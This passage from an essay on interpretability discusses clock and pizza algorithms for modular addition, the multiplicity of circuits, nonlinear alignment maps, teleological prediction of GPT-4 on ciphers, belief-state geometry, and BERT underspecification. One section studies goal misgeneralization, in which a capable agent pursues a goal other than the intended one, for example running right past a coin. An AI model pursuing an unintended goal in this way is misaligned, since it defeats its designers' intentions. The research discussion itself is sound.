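### Differences that don't matter

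Some differences between networks are too slight to support the argument. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, then

$$W_2P^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma(PW_1h + Pb_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1),$$

because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ possible orders, or about $10^{1166}$, so every such network has an enormous number of copies with different weight matrices and identical behaviour. But nobody needs an algorithm to see what the copies have in common. A researcher can match their neurons one to one, and any explanation in terms of neurons carries over once the neurons have new labels.

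At the other extreme, two networks may compute the same function using different algorithms, just as one program might sort a list with bubble sort and another with merge sort. Such networks give the same answers but reach them through different intermediate results.

Networks are good evidence for the algorithmic level only if they compute the same intermediate quantities in ways that differ by more than the labelling of their neurons. The most closely studied candidates are small networks that learn modular addition.

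### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised those pairs quickly, but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right.

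The trained network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and the attention heads and MLP do this with the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

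The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct.

With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 changes the angle by 112/113 of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 scores about 1.4.

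A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and found that a small change to the transformer produced a different procedure. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Holding the weights constant removed the easiest way to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$.

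Both networks usually placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention took the average of the two points. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. To find the sum, the network must find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

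The scores for an answer $c$ differ by one factor:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On a 12-hour clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the face and every possible answer scores zero.

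Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. One of their measures is 0 if $a - b$ completely determines the correct answer's score and close to 1 if $a - b$ doesn't affect that score. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle from the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. That single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time and three circles together 91%, so each circle helps with pairs that the others get wrong.

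These are two different algorithms by any reasonable standard, and they illustrate Kim's worry. The category "networks that add modulo 59" is rather like jade, because it covers more than one kind of thing. Someone who studied only clock networks might conclude that a single circle works equally well however far apart the two numbers are, which is false of pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that didn't arrange the numbers in circles.

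### One abstract algorithm for both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, which mathematicians call cosets.

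A neuron can pick out a coset if its input varies as a wave of the right frequency. Modulo 66, the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ repeats every six numbers, so it peaks at every multiple of 6. Modulo 67, the pattern doesn't repeat exactly, because 67 is prime. But $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/67)$ is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 61, and slightly lower at 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call a group such as {55, 61, 0, 6, 12} an approximate coset. On their account, a network learns a few frequencies. For each frequency, different neurons respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the neurons' combined output is highest at the number that all these cosets share.

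They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's attention settings. In the first layer, a single wave in each input fitted the vast majority of neurons well. In MLPs, they could replace every neuron with its fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. Deeper transformers needed extra terms that depend on $a + b$. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used every available frequency.

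Part of this agreement is a discovery, because the task doesn't require neurons to respond in waves, and a network that memorised a table of sums would not fit the description. The rest comes from leaving out the steps on which the networks differ. The abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines $a$ with $b$, which is where the clock multiplies and the pizza averages, so it can't be used to predict that a pizza circle will fail on opposite numbers.

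McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They also place it at Marr's computational level, which seems to understate their finding, since any two networks that add correctly agree at that level. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe the algorithm recovered from such networks in terms of trigonometric identities.

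*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes an even more abstract kind of agreement, in which four architectures all approximate one geometric map from a pair of points on circles to a single point on a circle, but use different intermediate representations. Different algorithms with the same outputs differ in their intermediate steps, so networks that agree only on this map share little more than the function they compute.

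*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proves more generally that if researchers may choose whatever level of abstraction makes two networks match, having the same interpretation amounts to no more than computing the same function. The question of whether two networks share an algorithm therefore has a useful answer only after someone has fixed the level. This makes it hard to use shared algorithms to decide which level to choose.

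*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which networks share an algorithm, from strong universality, in which they also share specific representations. Its example of weak universality without strong universality is networks that learned group operations, such as modular addition. This example is contested. McCracken and colleagues point out that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on another group operation, combining permutations, and found circuits based on cosets instead of the algorithm that earlier researchers had described.

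### One network, many algorithms

The argument so far has assumed that each network has a single algorithm to compare with those of other networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

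One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Consistency with the rest of the circuit rules out some of these choices, but evidently not enough to leave a single interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm.

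Some of this variety may be harmless. The count excluded trivial swaps of the labels 0 and 1, but it included the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation. If two neurons carry the same signal, it may matter little which one a researcher picks. The result that two different algorithms fit the same network is harder to dismiss.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues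 found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

A task with only four basic inputs gives an experimenter few ways to separate rival hypotheses. Work from 2026 only partly supports the expectation that larger models have less of this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different names for one mechanism.

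Separate networks trained on the same task vary too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All of them reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the relevant variable contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

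Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might not need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give identical predictions. If two explanations of a network both let engineers predict and control it, perhaps that is enough. The comparison is reassuring only if the rival explanations make the same predictions for every intervention that matters. The two algorithms for finding the larger of two numbers, discussed earlier, matched on every ordinary input but differed once someone intervened on the hidden neurons.

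### Any network, any algorithm

More interventions can't settle the matter if researchers can translate activations into an algorithm's variables however they like. In distributed alignment search, this translation, called an alignment map, is a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, however nonlinear.

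They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, judged by the kind of interchange interventions that researchers normally use. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some possible activation that leads to each output.
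- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, since each activation identifies its input, the map can look up the value the algorithm would compute from that input. Since every output has some activation that produces it, the map can also translate the swapped variables back into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then supplies all the structure, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

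Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. In one task, a language model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses between them. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, this algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of interchange interventions, although such models cannot do the task. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the relevant variables seemed harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but this pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps.

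The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers still have to find it. In the smaller network, one algorithm, which stores the first input, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older debate about triviality. Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a loose enough definition, every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the computation's steps. Many philosophers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure. Sutter's theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument because it holds even under interchange interventions, which test causal structure.

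### What could justify restricting the map?

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. If researchers use only linear maps, the theorem no longer applies, and an algorithm can fail the test. But this restriction is hard to justify without assuming the answer.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, so a variable stored along a direction is available to it immediately. However, several layers together can extract a variable stored nonlinearly, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store information this way.

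Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps did better as the language model learned the task, whereas their most complex maps worked almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps therefore seem to reflect more faithfully what the model has learned. But the researchers admit that they cannot formalize this intuition, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

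Linear maps can also place a variable in the wrong part of a network. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a network with an extra neuron that has no effect on the output, and a map that picks out a direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that carries a variable. Suppose the coordinates along these two directions are both $-1$ on the base input and $1$ on the source. Swapping the component along the 45-degree direction changes $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The output changes exactly as if the experimenter had swapped only the component that carries the variable, so the intervention succeeds even though half of the chosen direction has no effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

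Another option is to penalize complexity, so that a complicated map is preferred only if it fits much better. Researchers tried this with probes but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. That weighting again depends on the code.

Generalisation is probably the best justification, because it assumes less about how networks store information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, it scored poorly. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have transferred to the new ones. The test inputs must differ in kind from the training inputs, because the maps for random networks had already passed tests on unseen examples of the usual sort.

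### What a shared algorithm would show

Suppose researchers fix the level and the permitted maps in advance, train hundreds of transformers from different random weights, and find that every one uses the clock algorithm. This would answer Kim for that group of networks, since a discovery about one would be good evidence about the rest. It would also show autonomy in Knox's sense, because the algorithm would be the same even though almost every weight differed. The result might not extend to other designs, since holding the attention constant is enough to produce the pizza algorithm.

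The researchers would still have to test for closure separately. Nanda's formula leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and on some inputs that remainder could affect the answer. Hundreds of networks could all use the clock algorithm and still each have their own pattern of small errors.

Besides the clock, the same networks would also share the more abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe and, above that, the function itself. Each level is useful for different predictions. The abstract algorithm predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, and the clock predicts that a circle's scores won't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Sober's point also still holds, because an engineer who wants to predict the effect of deleting a particular neuron has to find out which frequency that neuron carries in that network, and the clock algorithm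 doesn't specify this.

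## Can a network be explained by its training objective alone?

If two networks can give the same answers by different algorithms, perhaps we can explain the answers without mentioning an algorithm. The training objective is much easier to state than what happens inside the network. "Predict the next token of this text" is one short instruction, although a full explanation would also have to describe the text.

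### The case for leaving the mechanism out

Biologists often explain an animal's abilities by the problem it has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and find them again months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on stored food. Someone who knew only this, and nothing about either bird's neurons, could guess that nutcrackers have the better spatial memory, and Balda and Kamil found in 1989 that they do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for a teleological approach to language models, which explains a system by the problem that shaped it. The paper places its analysis at Marr's computational level.

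Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. For next-word prediction, the loss is lowest when the network assigns every word its true probability given the text so far, and only one set of probabilities does this. Any two networks close to this optimum will therefore behave alike on the training text, whatever their architecture.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins extended this reasoning to the inside of the network. Their contravariance principle (2024) holds that, for networks of a fixed size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of it. They measure a task's difficulty at one layer by $m$, the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinearity that layer must use to solve the task. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns network A's activations into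 network B's at that layer and the next. Then at least a fraction

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

of A's neurons in the layer each match a single neuron in B, where $d$ is the number of neurons in A's layer. If the task forces the layer to use 300 of its 400 neurons, at least 75% of them must match. The reason, for ReLU neurons, is that each has a kink in its response where its input crosses zero, and no linear map can smooth out a kink. The kinks in the two networks therefore have to line up.

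Yamins and Nayebi also prove that in networks without redundant neurons, a linear match at the last layer almost always implies neuron-by-neuron matches in the earlier layers. In transformers, their results apply to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to single coordinates of the residual stream.

Contravariance fits the many XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network, since XOR is a very easy task. But nobody has established that large trained networks are free of redundant neurons, and Yamins and Nayebi leave this for future work. Their theorems also show only that two solutions match, so a researcher would still have to examine the inside of one network to find out how it works.

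### Decoding ciphers with a next-word predictor

McCoy and colleagues tried to predict the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without examining their internals. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but some shifts are more common online than others. People on forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers tend to use 1, the simplest shift, or 3, which Julius Caesar used. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the models would do best on the common shifts.

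They encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with each of the other 22 shifts.

They also predicted that the models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

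For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. The second factor does matter when a model is unsure of the letters. One test sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but ordinary English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 for "own", and GPT-4 wrote "own". With a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on improbable strings of words. With a shift of 10, which it had barely learned, it sometimes ignored the input and produced famous quotations, including the opening of "To be, or not to be".

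The approach also predicts where accuracy should not differ. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Mentions of ascending and descending order are much closer in number, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

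These are real successes, but they don't follow from the objective alone. A network with the lowest possible loss would decode a shift of 2 perfectly wherever the training text gives a coded message followed by its solution. To predict GPT-4's failures, McCoy and colleagues also had to assume that networks learn a task less well from fewer examples. They predicted that rare shifts would be harder than common ones, but not how much harder. They also could not fully explain why GPT-4 did worse with 13 than with 1 or 3, even though 13 was the most common shift in the text they counted.

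### Retests on reasoning models

In 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. On the cipher, o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

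How common a task was had a weaker effect. o1 scored about the same on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder. For example, when it had to sort words that all began with the same letter, it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Some differences appeared in the number of tokens o1 used for reasoning but not in its accuracy. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

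*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar case with DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly doubted its answer because it "does not make sense in English". This is only an anecdote, but we would expect it from a system that leans towards probable text. Current models are much stronger than either of these, so their accuracy on simple ciphers may reveal little. The amount of reasoning they use could be a better test.

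### Predicting a network's internal geometry

The objective can also help predict what researchers will find inside a network. Suppose a process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point sees the bits but not the current step. The process is a simple hidden Markov model, which emits tokens while moving among states the observer can't see. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to each step coming next.

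At first, the observer gives each step a 1/3 probability of being next. Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. The 0 must have been the fixed one, because the random bit is always followed by 0. The next step is therefore certain to be the random one. If the observer sees 1 and then 0 instead, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

| Bits seen | Probability that the next step is fixed 0, fixed 1, random | Chance that the next bit is 0 | Chance that the bit after it is 0 |
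|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next bit, but not for the one after it. The belief state therefore holds more than the next-token probabilities, and an observer needs it to keep predicting well.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent these beliefs. They used a process with three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the trained network's 64-dimensional residual stream on which the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went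 with which activation.

They then tried a process in which many different beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network closely followed the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, this geometry appeared only when they combined activations from all the layers. The last layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so a network can discard the other distinctions before that layer.

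The theory of optimal prediction doesn't determine how a transformer arrives at these beliefs. An ideal observer updates one belief after each token, but an attention head adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modelled this as the initial belief plus a separate correction for each token. In the three-step example, after 1 and then 0, this sum gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) instead of the correct (1/2, 1/2, 0). The negative number can't be a probability, so later parts of the network have to fix it. In the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, much as their equations predicted, and the correct geometry appeared only after the MLP.

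In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov processes. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of the activations encoding one belief with an encoding of another, the models' predictions generally moved towards those implied by the new belief.

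These models were still not ideal observers. For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also acknowledge that linear regression can find apparent structure that the network doesn't encode, and that their interventions may have worked only by changing the next-token probabilities. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a related warning that models can pass standard tests for a world model and still track its state incoherently.

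This is probably the best evidence that the objective can predict more than behaviour. But it connects the objective to the mechanism without showing that an account of one can replace an account of the other. Piotrowski and colleagues needed the architecture as well as the objective to predict the intermediate fractal, and all three groups had to examine activations to check their predictions. The groups also knew the process that generated their data, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

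### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), differed only in the random starting weights of their final classifier and in how training grouped the examples.

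On new examples of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies that failed badly seemed to treat a sentence as a bag of words, while the more successful ones used its syntax.

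The training task does not determine which of several rules a network learns, because they all score about equally well. For instance, if ignoring word order gives the wrong answer on only one training example in a thousand, a network that ignores it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. This problem is usually called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines it.

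A defender of the objective could expand the explanation to include the training text and the architecture, which *Embers of Autoregression* lists alongside the training task. But the 100 copies of BERT shared all three, so these factors might predict how often each rule will appear, but not which rule a particular copy will learn.

Even performance on the training distribution can vary between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. After accounting for noise from the finite test set, it estimates that the runs' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model therefore did not reliably reach the same performance or learn the same rule.

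### The right reward and the wrong goal

Suppose a game-playing agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, and during training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that seeks the coin and one that simply runs to the right will earn the same reward. If the designers later move the coin, the second agent will run past it while still skilfully avoiding obstacles.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from an ordinary loss of ability, in which the agent becomes clumsy. The researchers trained agents on varied video games and observed goal misgeneralization when they slightly modified the games. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making such an agent more capable can make matters worse,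 because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

The reward explains why both agents are good at avoiding obstacles, but not why one ignores the coin. More varied training can help, because it includes levels where the two goals conflict. This is in the spirit of contravariance, since a more demanding task rules out some solutions.

The other remedy is to change the objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising the average reward with minimising the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand and is worth 1 point, an agent that always runs right loses an average of only 0.001 points, so training may never correct this behaviour. But its regret on that one level is a full point. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization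 is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

### How much does a low loss guarantee?

For next-token prediction, we can say exactly how tightly the objective constrains behaviour. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a network's loss and the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. This equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the network's. For any type of text that makes up a fraction $f$ of the distribution, the average divergence on that type is therefore at most

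$$\frac{\delta}{f}.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 nats. On a type of text that makes up half the distribution, the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, so the network's probabilities are off by no more than 0.1 on average. On a type that makes up one part in 100,000, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is so loose that the network could do almost anything. If a type of text never occurs in training, there is no limit.

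The objective therefore explains behaviour well when the network is near the optimum, the inputs are common in training, and the loss penalises alternative behaviours. Shift ciphers with a shift of 2 are too rare in training to meet the second condition. The bound applies only to outputs, so even $\delta = 0$ would not determine which algorithm the network uses.

### One network, several objectives

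Most current language models learn first to predict text and then to follow instructions, and many also learn to reason through reinforcement learning. *Embers of Autoregression* set instruction tuning aside, on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training and probably does more to shape the model. In their later study of o1, McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete account must cover every type of optimisation applied to the system.

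McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improved scores to its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability to the training in next-word prediction that it probably also had. Similarly, some biologists attribute human back pain to the change from walking on four legs, for which the mammalian body evolved, to walking on two. Neither way of walking would explain the pain by itself.

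That explanation is plausible, but if the sensitivity had disappeared, the training in reasoning could have explained that too. Before the test, the researchers considered both outcomes possible. To predict the result, they would have needed to know how much of the earlier training's effect remains after the later stages. That depends on the length and order of the stages and on how much each one changes the weights, and the objectives specify none of these.

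## Are neural scaling laws universal in the physicist's sense?

How low a network's loss goes depends mostly on the size of the network and the amount of text it trains on, and engineers can predict it fairly well without looking inside the network. As models and datasets grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a neural scaling law. Models with quite different designs follow curves of similar form. Some researchers think this is an example of what physicists call universality, in which systems that differ in microscopic detail share the same large-scale behaviour. If so, networks can be described at a level far above neurons and circuits, where most of their details make no difference.

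### Boiling water and magnets

In a sealed container with the right amount of water, the liquid and the vapour above it have different densities. As the container heats up, the densities approach each other, and at the critical temperature $T_c$, about 374 °C, they become equal. Just below that point, the difference follows a power law,

$$\Delta\rho = c\,t^{\beta}, \qquad t = \frac{T_c - T}{T_c},$$

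where $c$ is the prefactor and $\beta$ is the exponent. Carbon dioxide has a much lower critical temperature (31 °C) and a different prefactor, but its exponent is the same, about 0.326. So is the exponent for the magnetisation of magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis. In all three, halving $t$ reduces the quantity to about 80% of its previous value. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, treats this kind of critical behaviour as the paradigm case of universality.

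Renormalisation explains the agreement. Let $m$ stand for the density difference or the magnetisation. Near the critical temperature, a coarse-graining step that makes the smallest visible length $b$ times larger multiplies $t$ by $b^y$ and $m$ by $b^x$, so

$$m(t) = b^{-x}\,m(b^{y}t).$$

If we choose $b$ so that $b^y t = 1$, this becomes

$$m(t) = t^{x/y}\,m(1).$$

For these systems $x \approx 0.518$ and $y \approx 1.587$, which gives the exponent 0.326. Both numbers are properties of the fixed point that all these materials approach under repeated coarse-graining. The material affects only the prefactor $m(1)$ and the critical temperature. Other details, such as the shape of the molecules, enter through irrelevant parameters, and their largest effect shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{t}$.

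The argument also shows that changing a magnet's symmetry or dimension can change its exponent. A magnet whose atoms can point in any direction has an exponent of about 0.37, and a two-dimensional version of the up-or-down magnet has an exponent of 1/8. Systems that share a fixed point form a universality class, and physicists can usually identify a system's class from its dimension and symmetries.

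### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

A physicist can calculate the exponent for water from a grid of up-or-down magnets, which looks nothing like water. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such a model explains because there is an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike: the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. In their view, the model doesn't explain by sharing features with the real system. One of their examples is a toy fluid whose particles hop between the points of a grid. No real fluid does this, but on large scales the toy fluid flows like a real one.

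Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that on this account, if the grid explains water because both belong to one class, water should explain the grid equally well, and nobody thinks it does. He also argues that the account may reduce to the view it opposes, since belonging to the same class seems to be a feature the grid and water have in common.

One reply is that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining, which is the pattern across the class rather than the behaviour of water in particular. The demonstration of irrelevance then explains the grid's behaviour and water's together. This answers the problem of direction fairly well, but it is less effective against the second objection, because the renormalisation argument for water and magnets does mention things they share, including their dimension and symmetry. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception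 of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that renormalisation can't by itself answer all the questions Batterman and Rice want it to.

Both sides of this dispute accept that, to explain a language model with a toy model, a researcher needs an argument that the differences between them don't affect the exponent. Otherwise, the two may have the same exponent by coincidence. For neural networks, this requirement matters more than which side is right.

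### The law and its constants

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained the Chinchilla models. It gives the loss as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

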